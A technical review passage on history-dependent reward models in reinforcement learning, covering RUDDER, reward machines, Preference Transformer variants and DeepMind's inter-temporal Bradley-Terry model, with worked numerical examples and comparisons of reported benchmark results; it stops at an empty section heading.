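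If the policy maximises the plain sum of rewards over complete episodes, this does no harm to its goal, as every trajectory has the total it should have. But most agents discount future rewards, and then it matters when a reward arrives. Suppose that in the 100-step task $\varphi$ rises to 100 at the first step and goes back to 0 when the agent picks up the key or the episode ends. Compare two agents:

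| | Picks up the key at step 10, on the treasure from step 20 to 100 | Never picks up the key |
|---|---|---|
| True return | 81 | 0 |
| Model's rewards | +100 at step 1, −100 at step 10, +1 per treasure step | +100 at step 1, −100 at step 100 |
| Model's return | 81 | 0 |
| Model's return with $\gamma = 0.99$ | 54.7 | 63.0 |

The model predicts both returns perfectly, but a policy trained on its discounted rewards would leave the key alone. The two wrong rewards of 100 give a mean squared reward error of 200. This is about twice the embedding-space LSTM's average on Timer, so errors of this size are plausible, at least for that architecture.

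*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that, when rewards depend on the state, exact returns determine the reward function except for additions of this kind (in a discounted form) and the rewards of transitions that can never occur. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), if the returns are known only up to a constant positive factor, the only further ambiguity in the reward function is that factor. The argument extends to a recurrent model if the visible and hidden states together are treated as the state. A recurrent model allows more additions than a memoryless one, since $\varphi$ can depend on anything in the hidden state.

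Scoring parts of episodes would reduce this freedom. A rater would give 0 to the first 50 steps of the agent without the key, whereas the model's rewards for those steps add up to 100. Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward*, dividing each trajectory into consecutive bags, each with its own score. They found that existing methods did worse as the bags got longer. Shorter bags require more scores from the rater, and the score for a bag in the middle of an episode must still take into account what came before it.

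### RUDDER and return decomposition

The same freedom can be used to help the policy learn quickly. When an agent receives its whole reward at the end of an episode, it is hard to tell which actions earned it. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) moves the reward to the steps that changed the chances of success. It trains an LSTM to predict the final return at every step and uses the difference between successive predictions as the reward. At the end, it adds a correction for any remaining prediction error, so that the total equals the actual return.

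In the five-step example, suppose the agent picks up the key in half of the episodes, can do so only at step 2, and always earns 2 if it has the key. The prediction after step 1 is then 1, halfway between 0 and 2. If the agent picks up the key, the prediction rises to 2 and stays there, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. If it misses the key, the prediction falls to 0 and the rewards are 1, −1, 0, 0, 0, so in both cases the policy gets its feedback at step 2, when the outcome is decided.

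This is the formula that Early and colleagues apply to the embedding-space LSTM, but RUDDER trains the prediction at every step, not just the last. Each intermediate prediction therefore estimates the return that an agent can expect at that point. Arjona-Medina and colleagues explain that an LSTM suits this method better than a network without memory because its successive predictions rely on the same stored information, so their errors tend to be similar and cancel when one is subtracted from the other. A network without memory makes a fresh estimate at each step, and every fluctuation becomes a false reward.

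The RUDDER paper proves that moving rewards within an episode leaves the best policies unchanged as long as the totals stay the same. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) proves the same for environments that the agent can only partly observe. Both proofs apply to undiscounted totals. Across 52 Atari games, adding RUDDER to an agent made it learn faster in 32 and reach higher final scores in 29. The advantage was largest in games where rewards come long after the actions that earn them. Arjona-Medina and colleagues list slow LSTM training, spurious rewards and trouble with very long sequences as limitations.

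RUDDER's rewards depend on how well the agents in the data usually do, and are not estimates of what a person thought of each step. The reward for picking up the key, for example, would change if those agents became better at finding the treasure. RUDDER also receives the true return of every new episode and can use it to correct its predictions, whereas a reward model has to score new episodes without being given their returns, so its errors stay in the total.

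Training at every step also doesn't guarantee that the right steps get credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe an "explaining away" problem, in which later states already contain the evidence of success, so the predictor can rely on them and ignore the action that caused it. They counter this by giving the LSTM the differences between successive steps, which contain less of the accumulated past. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) finds a similar weakness in models that score the steps of a written chain of reasoning. It treats the chain as a bag and each prefix as an instance. The last prefix is enough to determine the bag's label, so a model can predict every label correctly from that prefix alone, and its scores for the earlier prefixes may still be wrong.

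#### Simpler and more recent methods

*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) summarises several simpler ways of dividing up a return:

- Least-squares decomposition fits a reward for each state and action so that the rewards add up to the return, just as the memoryless network does.
- Uniform redistribution gives every step an equal share, which would be 0.4 per step in the five-step example.
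- Randomized return decomposition fits the rewards of a random selection of steps to the whole return, which makes the calculation cheaper and the estimate less accurate.

These methods all assume that the score is a plain sum of step rewards. Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards*, drop this assumption because people give more weight to moments that stand out. Their transformer predicts a history-dependent reward $r_t$ for each step and a weight $w_t$ that depends on the whole segment, and it fits the weighted sum $\sum_t w_t r_t$ to the score. It did better than existing methods in locomotion tasks, where the scores came from formulas, one of which emphasised the highest step rewards. With these weights, the step rewards need not add up to the score, so the guarantee about the best policies no longer applies.

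Several papers use redistribution outside robotics and games. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) applies it to conversations. It sets $\varphi$ to zero at the beginning and end of the conversation and rewards each turn that raises $\varphi$, so the total reward stays the same. *RREDCoT* (2026) adapts RUDDER to segments of a language model's reasoning. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) moves reward to the events that explain an outcome, however long ago they happened, and also preserves the total reward.

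Accurate predictions don't necessarily make good rewards. *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* (2026) turns predictions of a card game's outcome into rewards for each round, and tests the accuracy of the predictions separately from whether they help the learner. Separate tests seem sensible for recurrent reward models too, because the return errors in Early and colleagues' table are a poor guide to the reward errors.

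### Reward machines

An LSTM's memory is approximate, as the drifting hidden state in the Key task shows. A reward machine instead keeps its memory in a finite automaton. It has a fixed set of states $u$, a rule for moving between them when certain events happen, and a reward function that depends on the machine's current state, the observation and the action. The machine's state replaces the LSTM's hidden state $h$.

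The machine for the Key task has two states, "no key" and "key". It moves from the first to the second when the agent enters the key zone, and the treasure gives a reward only in the second. If the agent waits on the treasure without the key, the machine stays in "no key" however long the wait. Anyone can also read the two states and check that they are right.

The machine is less convenient when a task requires counting. In Charger, it needs a separate state for each of the 51 possible charge levels, whereas the LSTM uses two numbers.

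*Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (Rens and Raskin, 2020) describes a treasure hunt in which an agent finds a map, hires a guide, reaches the treasure and sells it to a jeweller, earning rewards of 10, 25, 90 and 35 in turn. If the agent instead sells the map to a jeweller straight away, it earns 10 and 60, and then nothing for visiting the other jeweller. To learn the reward model, the agent acts out sequences of events, records the rewards and builds a hypothesis, which it tests with further sequences. The agent must be able to reset the environment at any time.

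Rens and Raskin assume, as Gaon and Brafman do, that the agent receives rewards during an episode. Their methods therefore don't directly apply to the data that Early and colleagues use, in which a rater scores only whole episodes.

Reward machines also need a labelling function, which detects events such as "has found the map". In a grid world, this function can be a lookup table. With a robot's camera images, even recognising that a gripper has taken hold of a cup is a hard problem, and the machine's exact rules don't correct mistakes in the labels.

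Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, learn the events and the machine together, without observing rewards. They start from the behaviour of an agent that already performs the task well. If the agent acts differently in the same place depending on how it got there, the two histories must lead to different states of the machine. A solver then searches for events and transitions that satisfy this condition for every such pair of histories. They prove that histories of up to $|S|u_{\max}^2$ steps are sufficient, where $|S|$ is the number of world states and $u_{\max}$ is the maximum number of machine states. For a grid of 25 cells and at most three machine states, that is 225 steps. More than one machine can explain the same behaviour. Their examples are all grid worlds.

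A reward machine that predicts every reward may still leave out information the policy needs. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent that must fetch a key, enter a locked room with a toilet, and then sit on a sofa elsewhere. The smallest reward machine records only whether the agent has reached the toilet, since that is all the reward depends on. An agent in the corridor also needs to know whether it has the key, because it can't open the door without it. Wu and colleagues therefore learn a second automaton that predicts the next observation, and they give the policy the states of both. Their method was up to a thousand times faster than earlier ways of inferring such machines, but it too needs to be given a labelling function and rewards at every step.

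### Human scores and camera images

Early and colleagues left human scores and image observations to future work. Both are large gaps for a reward model meant to learn what people want from a robot or game character.

Their computed scores were far more precise than any a person could give. A program can distinguish an episode worth 43 from one worth 44, but a person would probably give both the same mark. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) instead assumes that raters sort whole trajectories into a few categories, which is easier for them. A five-point scale carries at most 2.3 bits of information per episode, however long the episode is, so the step rewards learned from it would be even less certain than those learned from exact returns.

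The evidence on images is a little better. RUDDER's LSTM read Atari frames in chunks of 500, along with the pixel differences between successive frames. This shows that a recurrent network can learn to predict returns from pixels. Because the scores came from the games, it doesn't show that the network can recover a rater's step-by-step judgements.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that most work still assumes human feedback reflects a Markovian reward. It lists only a few exceptions besides the work of Early and colleagues. One is the preference transformer of Kim and colleagues, who also trained an LSTM on human preferences as a baseline.

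## Preference transformers

An LSTM has to fit everything it will need later into a fixed-size hidden state, whereas a transformer keeps every step of a segment available and learns which earlier steps to use at each point. Kim and colleagues used a transformer in their reward model, the Preference Transformer, which learns from comparisons between segments. They also dropped the assumption that every moment counts equally in a rater's judgment. For each step, the model outputs a reward and an importance weight, which determines how much that reward counts toward the segment's score.

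### From a segment to a score

In one example segment, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant walks through a maze. The segment has $H$ steps, each with a state and an action. In the experiments, $H$ is 100, or three seconds of video.

The model turns each state and each action into a list of 256 numbers and adds a learned code for the step's position in the segment. It then applies causal self-attention, in which each step takes a weighted average of information from itself and earlier steps, while a mask blocks later ones. The result is a list of numbers $x_t$ that summarises steps 1 to $t$.

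From each $x_t$ the next layer, called preference attention, computes a query $q_t$ and a key $k_t$, which are lists of numbers, and the reward $r_t$, which is a single number. The inner product of step $i$'s query and step $t$'s key measures how strongly step $i$ draws on step $t$. The model converts these products into shares that add up to 1 for each $i$, and then averages over all $i$ to get the importance weight of step $t$:

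$$a_{i,t}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_t}}{\sum_{t'=1}^{H}e^{q_i\cdot k_{t'}}},\qquad w_t=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}a_{i,t}$$

This layer has no mask, so $w_t$ depends on the whole segment, including what happened after step $t$. The reward $r_t$ depends only on the steps up to $t$, because $x_t$ does. The score of a segment is the weighted sum

$$S=\sum_{t=1}^{H}w_t r_t$$

which replaces the plain sum in the Bradley-Terry formula.

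Suppose that segment A has three steps, in which the ant walks, turns towards the goal and walks on. The inner products for step 1 are 0.92, 0.41 and 0, which give shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With made-up numbers for the other two steps, the calculation is:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares for $i=1$ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Shares for $i=2$ | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Shares for $i=3$ | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
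| Importance weight $w_t$ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Reward $r_t$ | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Product $w_t r_t$ | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

Segment A scores 2.7. In segment B, the ant runs fast, falls over at step 2 and then keeps running. Its rewards are 4, 1 and 4, but the fall has a weight of 0.8 and the other steps 0.1 each, so B scores 1.6. The difference of 1.1 gives A a 75% chance of being preferred. If the model added up the same rewards without weighting them, B would score 9 and A would score 7, and A's chance would be 12%.

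### The policy gets the rewards without the weights

To train a policy, Kim and colleagues label every step with $r_t$ and leave out $w_t$. In the example, the policy receives a total of 7 for behaving as in A and 9 for behaving as in B, so it learns to run and topple, although the same model predicts that the rater will usually choose A.

Using the weights in policy learning would not be straightforward, and Kim and colleagues leave it to future work. A step's weight depends on later steps, which an agent learning as it acts has not yet reached. The weights also average 0.01 in every 100-step segment, so they measure how much a step matters relative to the rest of its segment, not how important the segment is as a whole.

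The comparisons don't determine the rewards either, since only the products $w_t r_t$ enter the prediction. For segment A, weights of one third each and rewards of 0.9, 6 and 1.2 would give the same products and the same score, but the policy would get 6 for the turn instead of 4. Such trade-offs are limited because one network produces the weights and rewards for all segments, but the training objective doesn't penalise them. If a step's weight is close to zero, its reward can be almost anything without affecting the training error, and the policy still receives that reward in full.

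This evidently didn't ruin the policies. In the two maze segments that Kim and colleagues plot, the unweighted reward rises as the ant nears the goal and falls when the ant flips over.

### The window slides during use

The model also reads a different amount of history in training than in use. When it scores a training segment, the reward at position 1 is based on one step, the reward at position 2 on two steps, and so on up to position 100. All 100 rewards enter the score. When it labels a long episode for the policy, it reads a window of the latest 100 steps, keeps only the reward at the last position, and moves the window forward by one step.

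With a window of three steps, the difference looks like this:

| | Steps read for each reward |
|---|---|
| Training on steps 1 to 3 | 1; 1–2; 1–3 |
| Labelling steps 3, 4 and 5 for the policy | 1–3; 2–4; 3–5 |

Once an episode has run for 100 steps, the policy depends entirely on the reward at the last position, which was only one of 100 outputs in the training score. If the model learned to put most of the weight on the middle of a segment, the comparisons would have had little effect on that reward.

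The model could also learn to do the opposite and put its entire evaluation of a segment into the reward at position 100, the only one that can take the whole segment into account. Each reward the policy receives would then evaluate the last three seconds, and one fall would lower about a hundred rewards in a row. This might usefully discourage falls, or it might punish the ant for getting up again. Training with segments of many different lengths would probably reduce the mismatch, because the last position would vary.

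### Results with human labels

Kim and colleagues compared the Preference Transformer with a Markovian reward model and an LSTM with a skip connection, which they adapted from Early and colleagues' paper to learn from comparisons. They trained all the policies with Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), an offline algorithm that learns from a fixed set of recordings without taking new actions. The reward model labeled the recordings with rewards. The policy read only the current state, and giving it some history lowered the scores.

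The researchers compared pairs of three-second segments themselves and could call a pair equal. They made 100 comparisons for the medium-sized mazes, 1,000 for the large ones, and 100 or 500 for the other datasets. Labelling most sets took ten minutes or less, but the large mazes and some of the locomotion data took one to two hours. Their written rule for the maze was to favour an ant that reaches the goal quickly, and to mark down one that has fallen or is heading the wrong way, even if it is closer to the goal.

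They also generated "scripted" labels with a program that always picks the segment with the higher total task reward, the benchmark's own hand-written reward. The table shows averages over eight training runs. Scores for AntMaze, the maze task, and for locomotion are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Scores for Robosuite, in which a robot arm lifts a cube or moves a can, are the percentage of successful attempts. The last column shows scores for policies trained directly on the task reward.

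| Tasks | Labels | Markovian | LSTM | Preference Transformer | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | human | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 | 58.79 |
| | scripted | 26.31 | 38.97 | 50.00 | |
| Locomotion | human | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 | 84.37 |
| | scripted | 79.60 | 85.56 | 80.10 | |
| Robosuite | human | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 | 78.56 |
| | scripted | 77.31 | 73.37 | 77.63 | |

With human labels, the Preference Transformer more than doubled the score of both other models on AntMaze. The researchers also watched pairs of trained ants without knowing which reward model had trained each one, and preferred those trained with the transformer.

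About 86% of the transformer's lead over the Markovian model in locomotion comes from one of the four datasets, so the lead is less solid than it looks. On that dataset, which records a one-legged hopping robot early in its training, the transformer scored 84.54 and the Markovian model 11.56, but the Markovian model's score had a standard deviation of 30 points between runs. On Robosuite, the transformer's lead is under 2 points. The LSTM scored 4 points below the Markovian model there, mainly because of a can-moving dataset from six operators of mixed skill, where it succeeded 30.5% of the time and the Markovian model 47.5%. Since the LSTM also has memory, memory alone doesn't explain the transformer's results.

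The scripted labels make the AntMaze result harder to interpret. They are sums of Markovian rewards, so a model can reproduce them without memory or importance weights, yet the transformer still beat the Markovian model by 50 to 26. Kim and colleagues suggest that access to history helps the model produce a reward that is easier to learn from. That may be right, but it is a different benefit from capturing how a rater's judgement depends on the past. In locomotion, the transformer's lead almost disappeared with scripted labels, and on one hopper dataset it scored 39 to the Markovian model's 80.

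#### The double backflip

Kim and colleagues give clearer evidence for memory by teaching the hopping robot to do two backflips in each jump. A reward model for this task has to account for how many times the robot has already rotated. Here the robot learned by trial and error. Every 10,000 steps, the researchers compared 100 pairs of segments, retrained the reward model and relabelled the robot's past experience. After three rounds, or 300 comparisons, the robot could do the double backflip, while a robot with a Markovian reward model failed to learn it. The researchers also show a triple backflip. They don't report results for an LSTM, so the experiment supports using history for this task but doesn't show that a transformer or importance weights are necessary.

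### Memory, weighting or tuning

The Preference Transformer differs from the LSTM in its memory and in how it adds up rewards. The original comparisons change both at once and don't include a transformer without importance weights or an LSTM with them. Later papers help somewhat to separate the two effects, but also raise the possibility that the Markovian model was poorly tuned.

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, trained a Markovian model on the same human labels for locomotion and Robosuite. They tuned it carefully and trained it on random sub-sections of the segments, which gave it more varied examples from the same labels. Its scores average 87.8 for locomotion and 79.7 for Robosuite, compared with the transformer's published 83.7 and 74.7, and it scored higher on five of the eight datasets. The transformer's published lead on these tasks could therefore come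 from a weak baseline. The comparison doesn't show that the Markovian model is better, because they did not tune the transformer with the same care.

The transformer's own scores have also varied between papers. An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, ran its official code and got an average of 70.2 on the four locomotion datasets, though they used only a fifth of the labels for one of them. On the hopper dataset that accounts for most of the original lead, they got 59.7 instead of 84.5. Scores on this dataset vary a lot even without a reward model, since IQL with the true task reward scored 83 for Kim and colleagues and 101 for An and colleagues.

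*PrefMMT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to separating memory from weighting. It keeps the sliding window but processes states and actions as two streams, because raters may care how they fit together, for example whether a robot moves a fragile object along a smooth arc. Each stream first goes through its own causal transformer. Cross-attention then lets each state draw on the actions so far and each action on the states so far, and the model averages the results into one reward per step. Zhao and colleagues describe these rewards as implicitly weighted, because attention shapes them. But the score is their plain sum, so the policy receives the same rewards that are added up when training the reward model.

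The PrefMMT paper reports results for the earlier models, retrained with 100 human comparisons per task, and for PrefMMT with either of its parts removed. MetaWorld is a set of tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Model | Reads history | Explicit weights | AntMaze | Locomotion | MetaWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian | no | no | 17.3 | 69.5 | 63.3 |
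| LSTM | yes | no | 9.4 | 66.9 | 62.4 |
| Preference Transformer | yes | yes | 41.1 | 83.0 | 62.3 |
| PrefMMT, separate streams only | yes | no | 37.8 | 71.3 | 62.5 |
| PrefMMT, cross-attention only | yes | no | 37.9 | 78.4 | 62.2 |
| PrefMMT | yes | no | 56.4 | 88.3 | 73.1 |
| Task reward | | | 48.8 | 76.0 | 62.6 |

On AntMaze, both cut-down versions of PrefMMT came within about 3 points of the Preference Transformer without importance weights. This suggests that most of the transformer's gain there comes from attention over the past. In locomotion the gap was 5 to 12 points, so the weights may matter more, but the models also differ in depth and in how they combine states with actions. The LSTM did worse than the Markovian model on all three sets of tasks, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to its difficulty with long-range dependencies. It may also be hard to train on so few labels, since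 many of Early and colleagues' LSTMs got stuck even with thousands of scored episodes.

The full PrefMMT did best on average in all three groups. Oddly, removing either part on MetaWorld lowers the score to the level of the Markovian model, so neither part helps on its own there. The full model is also the largest of the three versions, and the paper doesn't include a version of equal size without the separate streams.

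#### A bug in the maze

AntMaze is the best evidence for the Preference Transformer, which kept its lead there in Zhao and colleagues' rerun, even with a tenth of the labels for the large mazes. But An and colleagues left AntMaze out of their experiments because of a bug: the recordings use a new random goal in each episode, while the test environment always uses the same goal. When they also randomized the test goal, the average score of IQL with the true task reward fell from about 61 to 7.

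The same bug affected all the reward models, so it doesn't explain why the transformer did better than the others, though it makes it less clear what a high score measures. The most useful missing experiment seems to be an AntMaze test of a Markovian model tuned as carefully as Hejna and Sadigh's.

### Do the weights explain a rater's judgement?

Kim and colleagues plot the importance weights for one successful and one failed maze segment. The weights spike when the ant turns right towards the goal and when it flips over. Zhao and colleagues find similar patterns in PrefMMT's attention. In one failed run, attention to the actions rises sharply at step 53, when the ant flips, and stays high until step 84 while the ant struggles on the ground. The rater's choice may have depended on these moments, but the patterns don't establish this.

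The plots are weak evidence for that. A few segments can't show how often spikes occur at unimportant moments, and it is easy to find an event near a spike after seeing the spike. The raters' written rule also mentioned falling, so falls were bound to matter to them regardless of the weights.

The architecture is another reason to interpret the weights with caution. The weight at step 60 comes from $x_{60}$, which summarises everything up to that point, so a spike there could be a response to something at step 40. Different weights can also produce the same score for a segment, as in the example with equal weights. And a weight has to be read together with its reward. The fall in segment B had a weight of 0.8 because it lowered the average, while the turn in segment A had a weight of 0.5 because it raised the average. In PrefMMT, the attention weights don't multiply the rewards, so their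 connection to the final score is even less direct.

A direct test of the importance weights would be to ask raters which moments mattered. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) presents an annotation platform whose users can mark key time steps in a segment as well as compare segments. Researchers could check whether the weights are higher at the marked steps than elsewhere. They could also cut the high-weight moments out of a clip and see whether raters change their minds more often than after a random cut. Until somebody runs such tests, the weights are better treated as a debugging tool. A spike during an irrelevant camera movement would be worth investigating, but a spike during a fall is only weak evidence that the weights match what mattered to raters.

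### Mixed raters

Kim and colleagues labelled the data themselves because they expected crowdsourced labels to be noisy. Larger projects can't do this, and their raters may apply different standards. If one rater cares mostly about a steady gait and another about speed, a single reward model trained on their labels learns a blend of the two preferences.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, address this with a mixture of experts. Their model keeps PrefMMT's separate streams but has four copies of the cross-attention part, the experts, each of which produces its own rewards. A small network called the router reads a summary of the whole segment and assigns each expert a share $g_k$. The final reward is the weighted average of the experts' rewards:

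$$r_t=\sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k\, r_t^{k},\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k=1$$

If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and the experts' rewards are 2, 1, 0 and 1, the step's reward is 1.6. An extra penalty during training makes the router less likely to send everything to one expert. Yuan and colleagues report that without this penalty, the router uses only one expert within 1,000 rounds of training.

For locomotion and AntMaze they used labels from 100 crowdworkers, collected through *Uni-RLHF*. The averages were:

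| Tasks | Markovian | PrefMMT | PrefMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 60.7 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| AntMaze | 25.6 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| MetaWorld | 62.7 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

PrefMoE's gain over PrefMMT did not hold on every task. PrefMMT did better at opening a door (80.8% to 74.7%), and the Markovian model did best at closing a window. The paper's text puts PrefMMT slightly ahead on one of the two mazes, but its results table shows PrefMoE ahead, 65.1 to 60.4.

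Adding a second expert produced most of the locomotion gain, raising the average by 4.2 points, and going from two experts to four added another 2.7. With an extra 30% of the labels flipped, PrefMoE kept 88% of its original score and PrefMMT kept 74%.

It is less clear that the experts represent different kinds of rater, because the router receives the segment but not the rater's identity. If half the raters prefer segment A and half prefer B, PrefMoE still gives each segment one score, so like any other Bradley-Terry model, it can at best predict a 50% chance of either preference. It can learn that different standards apply to different kinds of segment. A larger network might achieve some of the same gain.

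One result in the paper suggests that differences between raters explain at least part of the gap between PrefMoE and PrefMMT. The two models did about equally well with labels from only 10 people, but the gap grew as the number of people rose to 100, with the total number of comparisons unchanged. Extra capacity alone would be expected to produce a gap with 10 people too. A model that takes the rater's identity as an input would separate the two explanations better, but its designer would then have to decide whose reward to train the policy on.

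For the policy, Yuan and colleagues use a sliding window and run the router once per window. Each expert's share of the reward can therefore change between steps, so a gait expert may dominate at one moment and a speed expert soon after.

### Hindsight and regret

The Preference Transformer uses the rest of the segment to set a step's weight but not its reward. Suppose the ant leaps at step 10 and lands on its back at step 14. The reward at step 10 can't depend on the landing, so the low rewards begin when the ant is already falling. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the reward depend on the next $k$ steps as well:

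$$S=\sum_t r(s_t,a_t\mid\sigma_{t:t+k})$$

Here $\sigma_{t:t+k}$ is the part of the segment from step $t$ to step $t+k$. The model first compresses this part into a short list of numbers. With $k$ of at least 4, the model can assign the low reward to the leap itself, where it is needed to train the policy. Recorded data include the steps after $t$, but an agent acting in real time would have to wait for them or predict them.

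According to Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Verma and Metcalf keep the weighted sum but take the weights from the attention of a transformer trained to model how the environment changes from step to step, rather than learning them from the comparisons. Such a model can learn from unlabelled recordings, which are plentiful, so the weights don't depend on a few hundred human choices. But they reflect what matters for predicting the environment, which may not be what matters to the rater. For example, a door that swings open unpredictably could get a high weight in a task that doesn't involve doors.

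Yu and colleagues also describe regret-based models, introduced by Knox and colleagues, which don't assume that raters add up rewards. These models score a segment by how good its actions were compared with the best available ones. Suppose one ant starts beside the goal and stands still, while another starts far away and walks straight towards it. If the reward is higher near the goal, the ant that stands still collects more of it. A rater who judges decisions would prefer the other ant, and a regret-based model can represent that preference without memory. Some choices that seem to depend on history may therefore have a simpler explanation.

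### Learning a policy without step rewards

If comparisons say so little about individual steps, one can try to train the policy without a separate reward model. Hejna and Sadigh go part of the way. Many reinforcement learning algorithms already learn a function $Q(s,a)$, the total discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. For a fixed policy, this function determines the reward:

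$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of the next state. If an action is worth 10 and the next state is worth 9, then with $\gamma=0.99$ the reward must be 1.09. Hejna and Sadigh put these implied rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and train $Q$ directly on the comparisons. Their method has about 280,000 parameters, compared with 2.9 million for the Preference Transformer, and it beat the transformer's published scores on five of eight datasets. It still assumes a Markovian reward, so it would have the usual trouble with a double backflip.

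An and colleagues drop step rewards entirely. They start from the Preference Transformer's architecture but remove the preference attention layer. Their network produces a list of numbers for each step, combines the lists and outputs one score for the whole segment. It can then predict which of two unlabelled segments a rater would prefer. The policy learns to act more like the preferred segment than the other one. Its distance $d$ from a segment is the average difference between the actions it would take and the recorded ones, and training increases

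$$\log\frac{e^{-d(\text{preferred})}}{e^{-d(\text{preferred})}+e^{-\lambda d(\text{other})}}$$

The factor $\lambda$, which is below 1, keeps the policy from drifting away from both segments at once.

An and colleagues noticed that a predictor trained only on the comparisons could predict a strong preference between two segments that overlapped almost completely. They added a penalty that pushes predictions for such pairs towards 50%. The problem also matters for the Preference Transformer, because its window moves one step at a time and the policy's reward could jump from one step to the next. Adding the penalty to the Preference Transformer raised its average score from 48.0 to 51.8 on pen handling with a robot hand, and from 44.1 to 49.4 in a simulated kitchen.

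The method without step rewards did better still, scoring 75.7 on the pen tasks and 51.0 in the kitchen. On six locomotion datasets it averaged 78.8, compared with 67.8 for the Preference Transformer. But another direct method, contrastive preference learning, scored below the Preference Transformer when Zhao and colleagues tested it with 100 human comparisons per task and without its usual pretraining. It scored 28.1 on AntMaze, 71.9 in locomotion and 37.6 on MetaWorld.

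An and colleagues' predictor can score a segment by the order of its steps, its peak or its ending, and no step reward can mislead the policy. But the distance weights all the actions in a segment equally. If a rater prefers a segment because of one good turn, training pushes the policy towards all 100 actions in it, including the clumsy ones.

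## Reward as the change in judged progress

Raters can point directly to the moments that led to their preference, which a comparison between two segments doesn't show. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected such feedback at DeepMind for an agent that follows written instructions in a simulated house. Their reward model reads the episode so far and outputs a number, called the utility, for how well it has gone. The reward at each step is the change in utility since the previous step.

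### Marking moments in one episode

The house, called the Playhouse, has randomly arranged rooms full of furniture and toys. One player, the setter, might ask the other, the solver, to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, or ask what colour the bed is. The agent plays the solver, and it first learned by imitating human solvers because people can hardly judge an agent that moves at random.

Comparing two episodes would have been awkward for raters, because episodes last five minutes and each has its own house, conversation and tasks. Starting two episodes from the same situation helps only briefly, because they soon diverge, and with a real robot it is hard to recreate the situation at all.

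Raters instead watched one recording from the solver's viewpoint, moved back and forth through it, and clicked on moments of progress or regress. If the instruction was to put the duck on the bedroom shelf, they were to give positive marks for picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf. They were to give negative marks for picking up the wrong object, wandering into another room or knocking things over. Raters also marked each of the solver's answers as right or wrong.

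Raters made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. Most episodes had only one rater. Some recordings showed two people playing together, and in others a second person took control when the agent failed, which provided examples of mistakes followed by corrections.

### The inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model

The method treats a positive mark as a preference for the moment after it over the moment before it, and a negative mark as the reverse. It is a Bradley-Terry model in which both options come from the same episode, hence "inter-temporal". Let $x_{0:t}$ be the pictures and dialogue up to step $t$, and $U(x_{0:t})$ the model's utility at that point. For every pair of times $t_1 \le t_2$ in an episode, the training program computes the utilities $u_1$ and $u_2$ and checks which marks lie between them:

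| Marks between $t_1$ and $t_2$ | Loss |
|---|---|
| Only positive | $-\ln\sigma(u_2-u_1)$ |
| Only negative | $-\ln\sigma(u_1-u_2)$ |
| None | $C\,(u_2-u_1)^2$ |
| Both kinds | none, the program skips the pair |

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the Bradley-Terry formula written in terms of the difference, and $C$ sets the weight of the unmarked pairs. The signs follow the pseudocode in the paper's appendix. The formula in the main text lacks the minus sign and has the two utilities in the opposite order.

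Take five moments from an episode. Moment 0 is the start. By moment 1 the agent has picked up the duck, which earned a positive mark, and by moment 2 it has crossed the room, which earned none. It then knocks over a lamp (negative) before moment 3 and puts the duck on the shelf (positive) before moment 4. The ten pairs give the following conditions:

- For 0–1, 0–2 and 3–4, the later utility should be higher.
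- For 1–3 and 2–3, the later utility should be lower.
- For 1–2, the two utilities should be equal.
- For 0–3, 0–4, 1–4 and 2–4, there is no condition, because both kinds of mark lie in between.

Utilities of 0, 2, 2, 1 and 3 meet all of these conditions, but so do 0, 2, 2, −5 and −4. With the second set, an agent that delivers the duck ends with a lower utility than one that never moved. The pair 0–4 could rule this out, but the program skips that pair.

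The marks give only the direction of a change, so its size has to come from other information, such as how often raters disagree. If raters mark a kind of event as progress 95% of the time and as regress 5% of the time, the loss from those marks is lowest when the utility rises by 2.9. If the split is 75% to 25%, the loss is lowest when the utility rises by 1.1. The size therefore partly reflects how consistently raters judge an event, which may have little to do with how much the event matters.

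The loss for unmarked pairs keeps the utility constant between events, so the reward comes at the moments raters clicked on. It also treats every missing mark as evidence that nothing changed, even if the rater overlooked a change.

### Memory and extra training tasks

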